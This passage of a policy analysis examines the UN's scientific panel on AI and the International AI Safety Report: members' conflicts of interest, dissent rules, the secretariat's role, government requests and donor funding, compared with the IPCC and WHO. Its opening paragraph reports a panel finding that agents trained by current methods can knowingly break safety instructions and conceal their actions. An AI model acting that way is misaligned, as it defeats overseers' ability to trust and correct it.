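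The September brief on OpenAI's agents was a harder test. Microsoft, which employs Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is a large shareholder in OpenAI, while Google and Meta are competitors. But according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary, the main concern in the brief was that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, which is awkward for every company that trains such agents. Excluding everyone with a stake would have removed some of the members who know most about training. As far as the public record shows, the panel has not said whether any of them recused themselves.

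The EU's question about members' institutions also has a concrete example in Mila, Bengio's institute. Mila has said that people from its community contributed to the report, and has described its own "involvement at various levels" in the UN work. The report's credits list the 40 members, the secretariat, some UN departments and the donors, but no group of contributors from Mila. Its "community" may include other panel members, or Bengio's staff may have helped him with his share, as professors' staff often do. Either would be compatible with limits on access if the panel knew about it. Naming the helpers and their tasks would show what Mila's involvement was.

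In the meeting, the EU asked how the panel avoids bias when it informally consults outside experts. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members divided the drafting. The co-chairs did not directly answer these questions, though Bengio had said earlier that the panel might set up a mechanism for outside consultation. Delegations could also submit questions in writing, but no written replies appear to be public.

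### How a member can object

In Madrid, the members discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion could hold up the whole report. Bengio told the Assembly that they settled on a final "go/no-go", in which each member would have time to read the finished text and then sign off or register a disagreement, which the panel would print at the end. Nobody registered one. He said no member can veto the majority's view because the report can be published despite an objection.

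The UN Panel's rules protect its reports from a veto by any one member, so a member with a nervous employer or government cannot stop a report. By contrast, a single government can block an IPCC summary. The final sign-off is less useful to a member who objects to one sentence. Most people would let the sentence stand rather than dissent formally from colleagues they will work with until 2029 over a few words in a 59-page document.

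It is less clear how much agreement a sentence needs to be included in the report. Bengio told the Assembly that the members sought consensus, but that this sometimes meant writing about things on which "there's a sufficient majority that agrees". At the launch, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". According to the report's disclaimer, "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Ressa's description is hard to reconcile with the other two. Most likely, a large majority agreed on each passage and all 40 members then accepted the whole report.

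If so, readers cannot tell a sentence that all 40 members support from one that 25 support and 15 tolerate. Ressa also said that members can register that they cannot support a wording, and that this dissent "stays visible". It may be visible to the other members, but everyone else has only the general disclaimer.

### Who runs the secretariat

Oweke recalls that governments wanted to draw on the UN bodies that deal with AI, which already met in an inter-agency working group, instead of leaving the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

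The *Preliminary Report* names 21 people in the panel's secretariat. Nine work for the digital technology office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the whole operation. The other eight handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, help with editing and drafting. The remaining nine are "rapporteurs" from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. One comes from the Department of Peace Operations, although the panel is not allowed to assess military AI.

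In its *FAQ*, the UN says it does not direct the science or approve the findings, and it describes the secretariat's role as "enabling". The *FAQ* also allows secretariat staff to provide "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", so their work can go beyond arranging meetings and travel.

According to a footnote in the *Preliminary Report*, the three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on the content and language of the text, and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. This division is sensible because nobody at the digital technology office can order them to change a finding. But they must also share what they produce as part of the secretariat, so the office may well see drafts before publication. The footnote does not cover the nine rapporteurs, whose employers run their own AI programmes.

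The panel's members wrote that companies, governments and scientists need a more lasting forum for discussing advanced AI. They called a platform based at the UN "one promising option" that would complement existing summits, standards bodies and industry groups. Who drafted this passage could matter, because it comes close to a recommendation and the UN's digital technology office would be glad to see it in print. Forty experts brought together by the UN could easily reach the same view unaided, but the public record does not show who wrote the passage or whether UN staff commented on it.

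At the launch, Guterres introduced the report and then left the room "in full respect for the panel's independence", so that the co-chairs, Ressa and Bengio, could take questions alone. Before leaving, he told governments "do not wait". This was his own political message, which he is entitled to give, but a viewer could have mistaken it for the panel's advice. Ressa and Bengio spent much of the session explaining that the panel does not give advice. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized".

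### What governments wanted in the text

Almost every delegation that spoke on 19 June praised the panel's independence, and many also said what they hoped it would write. The United States did not speak. The table compares some of these requests with what the panel published or planned twelve days later.

| Speaker | Request on 19 June | In the *Preliminary Report* |
|---|---|---|
| India | Equal attention to how developing countries can benefit; strict adherence to the mandate | Opportunities as well as risks, with a section on science, health, education and farming |
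| Russia | Nothing on military AI; political neutrality; a focus on the "global majority" | No assessment of military AI; several findings on unequal access |
| China | Practical recommendations; more sharing of open-source AI | No formal recommendations; a page on the benefits and dangers of open models |
| France | Complete independence from power and money; no fear of raising the alarm | A warning that outcomes may be catastrophic |
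| South Korea | A copy before the governments' talks in Geneva | Publication five days before the talks |
| EU | Briefs on nine subjects, including children, jobs and cybersecurity | Plans for briefs on child safety, the environment and other subjects |

The matches are poor evidence of influence. The members had evidently finished most of the text by 19 June, since Bengio could already report that nobody had used the right to dissent. Several requests also repeated what the resolution says. Russia, for instance, asked for military AI to be left out, but the Assembly had already excluded it.

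Governments also wanted different things from the panel, which would have made it hard to please them all. India worried that risks might become the panel's "sole focus", and Morocco asked it to cover AI's contribution to development as well as its risks. France encouraged the members to sound the alarm.

Most of this was ordinary consultation. The delegates spoke in public, for a few minutes each, and attached no threats. Governments need a chance to say which questions matter to them, or the panel may answer questions that none of them raised. India came closest to a warning when it said that keeping to the agreed balance was "essential to maintaining confidence in the process". This could simply mean that the panel should respect its mandate. It could also sound like a condition, because India is a large state that will take part in the 2027 review of the arrangements.

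The co-chairs resisted requests for recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked which concrete recommendations the panel was considering, and Bengio answered that it was considering none. China asked for "actionable" recommendations about an hour later, and several other delegations also kept using the word. The published report contained no formal set of recommendations.

The members may themselves have given governments more influence over what the panel studies. Among the next steps in the *Preliminary Report*, they wrote that the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States" and would take account of the outcomes of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where governments discuss the panel's findings. The resolution lets the panel choose the subjects of its briefs, so it can presumably decline a task. But the members are unpaid and have limited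 time, so if they accept many assignments from governments, they will have less time for subjects that governments would rather avoid.

So far the panel's members have used their freedom to choose their topics. The plans they published in July listed briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Their first brief, issued in September, was on the loss of human control over AI agents, which was on neither that list nor the EU's. They released it unedited while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Some governments had asked for more about opportunities, but the members did not follow that request in this brief.

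### The July criticism

Tucker and colleagues published their critique a week after the *Preliminary Report*. They questioned the panel's emphasis and objected that the panel had not published members' declarations, explained how it settles disagreements, or separated its scientific work from the secretariat. They were also unsure whether governments could filter its findings, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries.

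The complaint about declarations was right. The UN Panel is less open than WHO, which summarises its experts' relevant interests, and the EU, which publishes declarations for its own AI panel.

They were partly right about disagreement. Bengio had described the final sign-off to the Assembly three weeks earlier, but a reader of the report would not have known this, and readers should not have to search a long machine-generated transcript to find the panel's decision rule. He also did not specify what share of the members counts as a "sufficient majority".

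They were less fair about the secretariat, because they did not mention the footnote on the drafting staff, which partly provides the kind of separation they asked for. They had a stronger point about the digital technology office, which still coordinates the work and has policy aims of its own. The UN's statement that nobody at the UN approves the findings answers most of their doubt about filtering by governments, and the resolution contains no procedure for governments to approve the text.

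Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Their example, an estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks, is not the best one, because the estimate appears to come from METR, an independent evaluator. The reference list includes better examples, such as Anthropic's technical report on one of its own models, a blog post by Google's chief executive and an OpenAI announcement about its fundraising. The panel often has nothing better to cite, but it could still mark which claims depend on a company's own account.

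Virginia Dignum and four co-authors proposed that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, release records of its deliberations, and set out competing views with a stated level of confidence in each. They also proposed that the UN and its member states create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and insulate the panel from its donors and its secretariat. Dignum wanted the panel to succeed, having served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating it.

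Their proposal to publish records of deliberations conflicts with confidentiality, which Ressa presented as a safeguard against interference. The EU had also asked for tighter control over who could follow the discussions. Members would probably speak less freely if an employer or ministry could read their remarks. The panel could reduce the conflict by keeping drafts closed until publication, then releasing the main comments and replies without naming who made them. It would have little reason to keep a method for reaching conclusions private.

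### The September headline

On 25 September the British news outlet *Byline Times* published Ahmed's investigation under a headline beginning "UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest". In the subheading, it alleged that the "supposedly independent panel" had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies the panel had assessed.

The headline does not distinguish a journalist's allegation from an admission by the UN, which is a different kind of evidence. It attributes only one word, "Conflicts", to the UN. An official may have conceded that a particular donor or member had a conflict that nobody had dealt with, which would be a serious admission. The official may equally have confirmed only that members had declared some interests, as the resolution requires all of them to do.

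As far as the public record shows, the UN has not named a conflict, said whom it concerned or described a remedy in any statement of its own. The headline therefore does not establish that the UN found anything wrong with the panel's work. It does show a drawback of keeping declarations private. If the members' declarations had been public in July, readers could have compared the allegation with them, and an official's choice of word would have mattered much less.

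The members' disclosures would not have answered every question about independence, because the duty to disclose applies to members and not to the foundations and governments that pay for the work. A member would have to declare a personal tie to a donor. But if a donor has an interest in an AI company that no member is connected to, the members could all complete their forms correctly without mentioning that interest.

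### By December

The panel's public safeguards appear to have changed little between June and early December. Since the July criticism and the September article, the panel does not appear to have published declarations of interest, recusal rules or a written method, or announced a conflict-of-interest committee. It may have tightened its internal practice without announcing it, as Bengio had told the Assembly that the members wanted to refine their processes. The members had spent their first months rushing to meet a deadline, but that is a weaker excuse for unfinished rules at the end of the year than it was in July.

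The members' first full annual report is due in 2027. Governments will also hold the next Global Dialogue in New York that year and review the wider agreement that led to the panel's creation. The members will then have to defend their methods to the governments that can rewrite their terms. They can publish those methods earlier without governments' agreement.

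## Who pays for the panels, and what donors can do

Governments and foundations help pay for the UN Panel, and the British government supplies most of the Safety Report's secretariat. Neither panel appears to have published a budget. Outsiders know much more about how the IPCC and WHO are funded, and both have recently lost their largest donor.

### How money works without instructions

The main risk of earmarked funding is that a donor can influence a panel by choosing what to pay for. Suppose a foundation offers to fund a brief on AI in schools but not one on the power of large AI companies. The members may write an honest brief on schools, but the staff who work on it have less time for the one on companies.

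Short grants can make staff cautious. If their contracts last a year, they may be asking a donor for renewal just as the panel's members finish a report. A coordinator could then worry about a paragraph on the donor's country even if the donor has said nothing about it.

Governments and companies also contribute in kind, for example by lending staff or meeting rooms. The lender usually decides which employee to send and can call that person back. These contributions are easy to leave out of the accounts because they involve no payment.

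A threat to withdraw funding works best when the panel cannot replace the money, so a body with one main donor has more reason to give in. American lawmakers threatened IARC's funding in 2017, but the agency kept its verdict on glyphosate.

### How the IPCC replaced American money

The IPCC charges no membership fees. Governments contribute voluntarily to a trust fund, which pays for the secretariat, meetings and the travel of scientists from poorer countries. The United States was long the largest contributor, and the EU, Germany, Japan, Norway and Britain have also given regularly.

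In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that American support over ten years had totaled $31.1 million. The State Department gave $19 million, and the National Science Foundation provided $12.1 million in technical support. The GAO also found that the agencies had not shown this money in their budget documents or on their websites, so even a large and legitimate contribution to a public body was hard for taxpayers to find.

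By the mid-2010s the United States was giving the trust fund of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) about $2 million a year, roughly two-fifths of the fund's income by press estimates at the time. The first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. That November French President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover the gap, and Britain said it would double its own contribution. The IPCC set up a task group on its finances and published its special report on 1.5°C of warming on schedule in October 2018.

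American payments later resumed, then stopped again under the second Trump administration. The remaining governments nearly failed to agree on a budget for 2027, which was a more serious threat because without a budget the panel could not have spent money it already had. A government that controls spending can therefore put as much pressure on a panel as one that provides the money.

### What WHO lost

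WHO charges its member countries dues, called assessed contributions, which it sets mainly by the size of each country's economy. For 2022 and 2023 the dues came to about $957 million, or 14 percent of an approved budget of $6,726 million. WHO depended on voluntary contributions for the rest, and most of these were earmarked. By WHO's own figures, donors specified the use of 88 percent of the voluntary money they gave in 2020 and 2021.

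The United States contributed $1,284 million to WHO in 2022 and 2023, more than anyone else and equal to 19 percent of the approved budget. Its share of WHO's actual income was a few points lower, because WHO raised more than it had budgeted. Without the US contribution, $5,442 million of the budget would have remained, and every other contributor would have had to give about 24 percent more to restore the total.

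For any panel, if the largest donor gives a share *s* of the total and then stops, the others must increase their contributions by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace it. They must give 25 percent more if the donor gave a fifth of the total, and twice as much if it gave half. For the IPCC in 2017, replacing a share of two-fifths meant an increase of about two-thirds. European governments could afford that because the gap was only about $2 million.

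They could not do the same for WHO. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion its staff had first proposed. WHO then planned to cut nearly a quarter of its workforce. Other rich countries were also reducing their aid, so the American exit was only part of the reason for the cuts.

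Earmarking made the damage uneven. The Associated Press reported in early 2025, citing internal WHO documents, that American money had paid for more than 60 percent of the tuberculosis work in Africa, in the western Pacific and at headquarters. Some programmes therefore depended on one government for most of their money, even though the American share averaged 19 percent.

### The cost of the Safety Report

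Britain, Canada and Mila do not appear to have published what they spend on the Safety Report. The credits give only the number of staff. If each of the nine British staff cost £90,000 a year, including pension and overheads, the government would be paying about £800,000 a year. Mila's five people would cost another £450,000 at the same rate. These are guesses based on ordinary professional salaries, and they leave out travel, design and any payments to writers.

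Mila receives money from the Canadian and Quebec governments for its general work, so Canadian taxpayers may be supporting the report indirectly. But nobody has said how much of that money goes to the report.

Britain supplies 64 percent of the secretariat's staff. If it left, Mila would have to increase its own contribution by 180 percent to restore the total. By this measure, the Safety Report depends on its main supporter far more than WHO ever depended on the United States. But nine staff cost little enough that many of the countries on the Expert Advisory Panel could pay for them, so the harder problem in finding the report a new home is probably agreeing on who should host it.

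### What the UN pays for

The UN General Assembly provided no new money for the UN Panel's staff, so the regular budget, which comes from member states' dues, covers little more than the time of existing UN staff. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* noted that the UN's digital technology office had only "a handful of posts secured" and relied heavily on voluntary funding.

Those resources were already shrinking. In December 2024 the United Nations budget committee heard that several departments had received only part of their approved funding because the UN was short of cash. Member states owed a record $1.57 billion in dues at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them that the UN faced financial collapse. An office this short of money has good reason to accept donations without questioning the donors closely.

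The UN Panel's 40 members receive no pay. By contrast, the EU pays the experts on its AI panel for specific contributions and covers their travel, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. The UN members' employers therefore bear much of the cost. If each member gives the panel one day a week, employers are donating the time of eight full-time experts. Eight members hold company posts, so some of this help presumably comes from firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. This help does not appear in the panel's list of donors.

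### The four named donors

The United Nations described the support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund only as "financial and in-kind contributions". It gave no amounts or conditions, but said the panel could not have done its work without these donors. Since there were only four donors, at least one must have provided a quarter or more of the total value.

A draft resolution that the United Nations (2025) published in early June invited voluntary contributions without requiring anyone to disclose them. Negotiators added a requirement to make them public in the next draft, which the United Nations (2025) issued later that month, but did not specify whether this meant the amount, the terms or only the donor's name. A list of names does not provide the "full transparency" that the resolution gives as its aim, although the UN can argue that it is enough.

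Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms should depend on three rich governments and a foundation "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The funding does look awkward, but it is hard to see who else would have paid at short notice. The panel's findings on concentration also suggest that these donors did not deter its members from addressing the subject.

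In June, Bengio asked the General Assembly for money for the panel to meet in person, according to the UN transcript. The panel met in person once before its first report, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. The earlier UN advisory body that proposed the panel had met in person three times in about eight months. If members can meet only when a government pays, that government may also have some say over where and when they meet.

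### The fund that raises the money

Some of the money may pass through the Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN set up in 2023 to pool donations for several digital projects. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) invites donors to support the panel. It gives fundraising targets for other projects, such as $2 million for a network of mayors, but none for the panel.

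The fund's official accounts, UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), list every donor up to the end of 2025. The Gates Foundation gave the most, $2 million of the $8.58 million total, or 23 percent. Without that money, the other donors would have had to give 30 percent more to reach the same total. Germany gave $753,086, all of it before 2025. The Omidyar Network Fund gave $750,000, including $400,000 in 2025. Japan and Spain are not listed, so any support they gave the panel came either after 2025 or through another channel.

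The panel's budget can't be worked out from these figures, because UNDP does not break donations down by project. But the fund has come to depend on a few donors. In 2025 it received $1.42 million, 81 percent of it from the Gates and Omidyar foundations, and passed on $2.88 million. Two more years of similar income and spending would leave it almost empty.

Donors have no seat on the committee that runs the Digital Cooperation Fund. Under the fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025), the committee's voting members are the digital technology office, the United Nations University and the UN Development Programme. They decide how to spend money that donors have not earmarked. If they disagree, the chair, who comes from the digital technology office, decides.

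This arrangement protects projects from donors but gives one UN office a great deal of power. The fund's staff, who review spending proposals, work in that office. By the end of 2025, the office had received nearly a third of the money the fund had paid out. At least two of its officials work for both the fund and the panel's secretariat. None of this is secret or unusual for a small UN office, but the panel's members depend on the same office for staff and fundraising, which makes the office harder to criticise.

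Donors can still influence which subjects the Digital Cooperation Fund chooses. Under its terms, the fund will add new areas of work "as new policy windows open and donor interest rises". The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) records that the fund had also supported the advisory body that proposed the panel, so its donors helped pay for the proposal as well as for later work to keep governments interested. That gives them a reason to want the panel to succeed, though not necessarily to want a particular finding.

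Foundations can also give money directly to the digital technology office for a single purpose. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists $1 million for the office to develop plans for AI centres in countries that lack them. The grant is unrelated to the panel, but it exceeds the Omidyar fund's total contributions to the pooled fund by the end of 2025. An office with few permanent posts will tend to hire people for the work that donors choose.

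### Spain's three million euros

Spain has been more open than the other donors about what it hopes to gain. In May 2025 its government approved €3 million for the digital technology office, more than twice what the pooled fund raised that year. The money was for a new division in Valencia, partly to help the region recover from the floods of October 2024. *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, gives another aim, to "move the Spanish model of artificial intelligence to the center of international negotiations".

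At the time, Spain's ambassador was one of the two diplomats leading the talks on the panel's design. According to *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025), the Valencia division would research AI standards and policy and, for two years, support the secretariats of the UN's new digital initiatives. When the Assembly appointed Román Orús to the panel, the ministry's announcement (2026) also mentioned Spain's role in the negotiations and the UN laboratory Spain was financing in Valencia.

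This is the best public example of earmarking close to the panel. A government with its own model of AI policy to promote paid for UN staff who were to help with the initiatives that discuss such policy. If the two years began when Spain signed, its support will come up for renewal around mid-2027, when the panel's first full annual report is due. This does not show that Spain bought a seat on the panel or a favourable finding. Ministers often exaggerate what a grant will achieve, and many countries that gave nothing also have a member. It is also unclear whether this is the Spanish contribution the panel acknowledged in July.

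### Remedies and their costs

Tucker and colleagues want pooled or ring-fenced contributions to replace earmarked national ones. Ring-fencing is a kind of earmarking, since it ties money to the panel, but it leaves the members free to choose their subjects. The existing pooled fund could provide money on these terms, but it is run by the digital technology office, and the same critics want to separate the panel from that office. A pool under another UN body would suit them better, though it would take time to set up and would need its own staff.

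WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps until they cover half of its core budget, by 2030 or 2031. Dues seem safer than donations because governments owe them, but a government can still refuse to pay, as the UN's cash shortage shows. Dues would also bring the UN Panel's costs into the Assembly's budget negotiations, where governments could punish it for an unwelcome report.

A cap limits how much a body can depend on one donor. In 2000 the UN General Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget that any country pays from 25 to 22 percent, mainly because the United States wanted to pay less. IPBES instead limits private contributions, which may not exceed public ones in any two-year period. A limit of 20 percent per donor would require the UN Panel to have at least five donors, and the Panel has named four.

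Longer grants reduce the pressure to please a donor every year. The Ford Foundation gave the International Panel on the Information Environment, another scientific body, $700,000 for three years as general support, which the recipient can spend as it sees fit. The foundation published the amount, purpose and dates. Governments find it harder to promise money for several years because most of them approve spending annually.

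| Remedy | Main cost | A body that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Governments must agree on the budget, and some may not pay | WHO, for part of its budget |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers gain power, and it is harder to trace who paid for what | Digital Cooperation Fund |
| Cap on donors | The body may have to refuse money, or others must pay more | UN regular budget; IPBES, for private money |
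| Multi-year pledge | The donor commits money before seeing results | Ford Foundation, for the information panel |
| Published terms | Some donors may prefer privacy | Ford Foundation, for amounts, purpose and dates |

Publishing the terms would cost the least and could happen first. It would let outsiders see how dependent a panel is on a donor and whether the donor had asked for anything, though it would not reduce that dependence. Pledges covering the members' full three-year term would do more to protect the UN Panel, especially if several donors made them and none provided more than a fifth of the money. The Safety Report would benefit most from having two or three more governments supply staff, since a cap on any one donor's share would have little effect while Britain provides most of the staff.

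Membership dues probably can't fund either panel, because the Safety Report has no members to charge and the UN is cutting posts it already has. Each of the four named donors could publish its own agreement with the UN now, without waiting for either organisation to change its rules.
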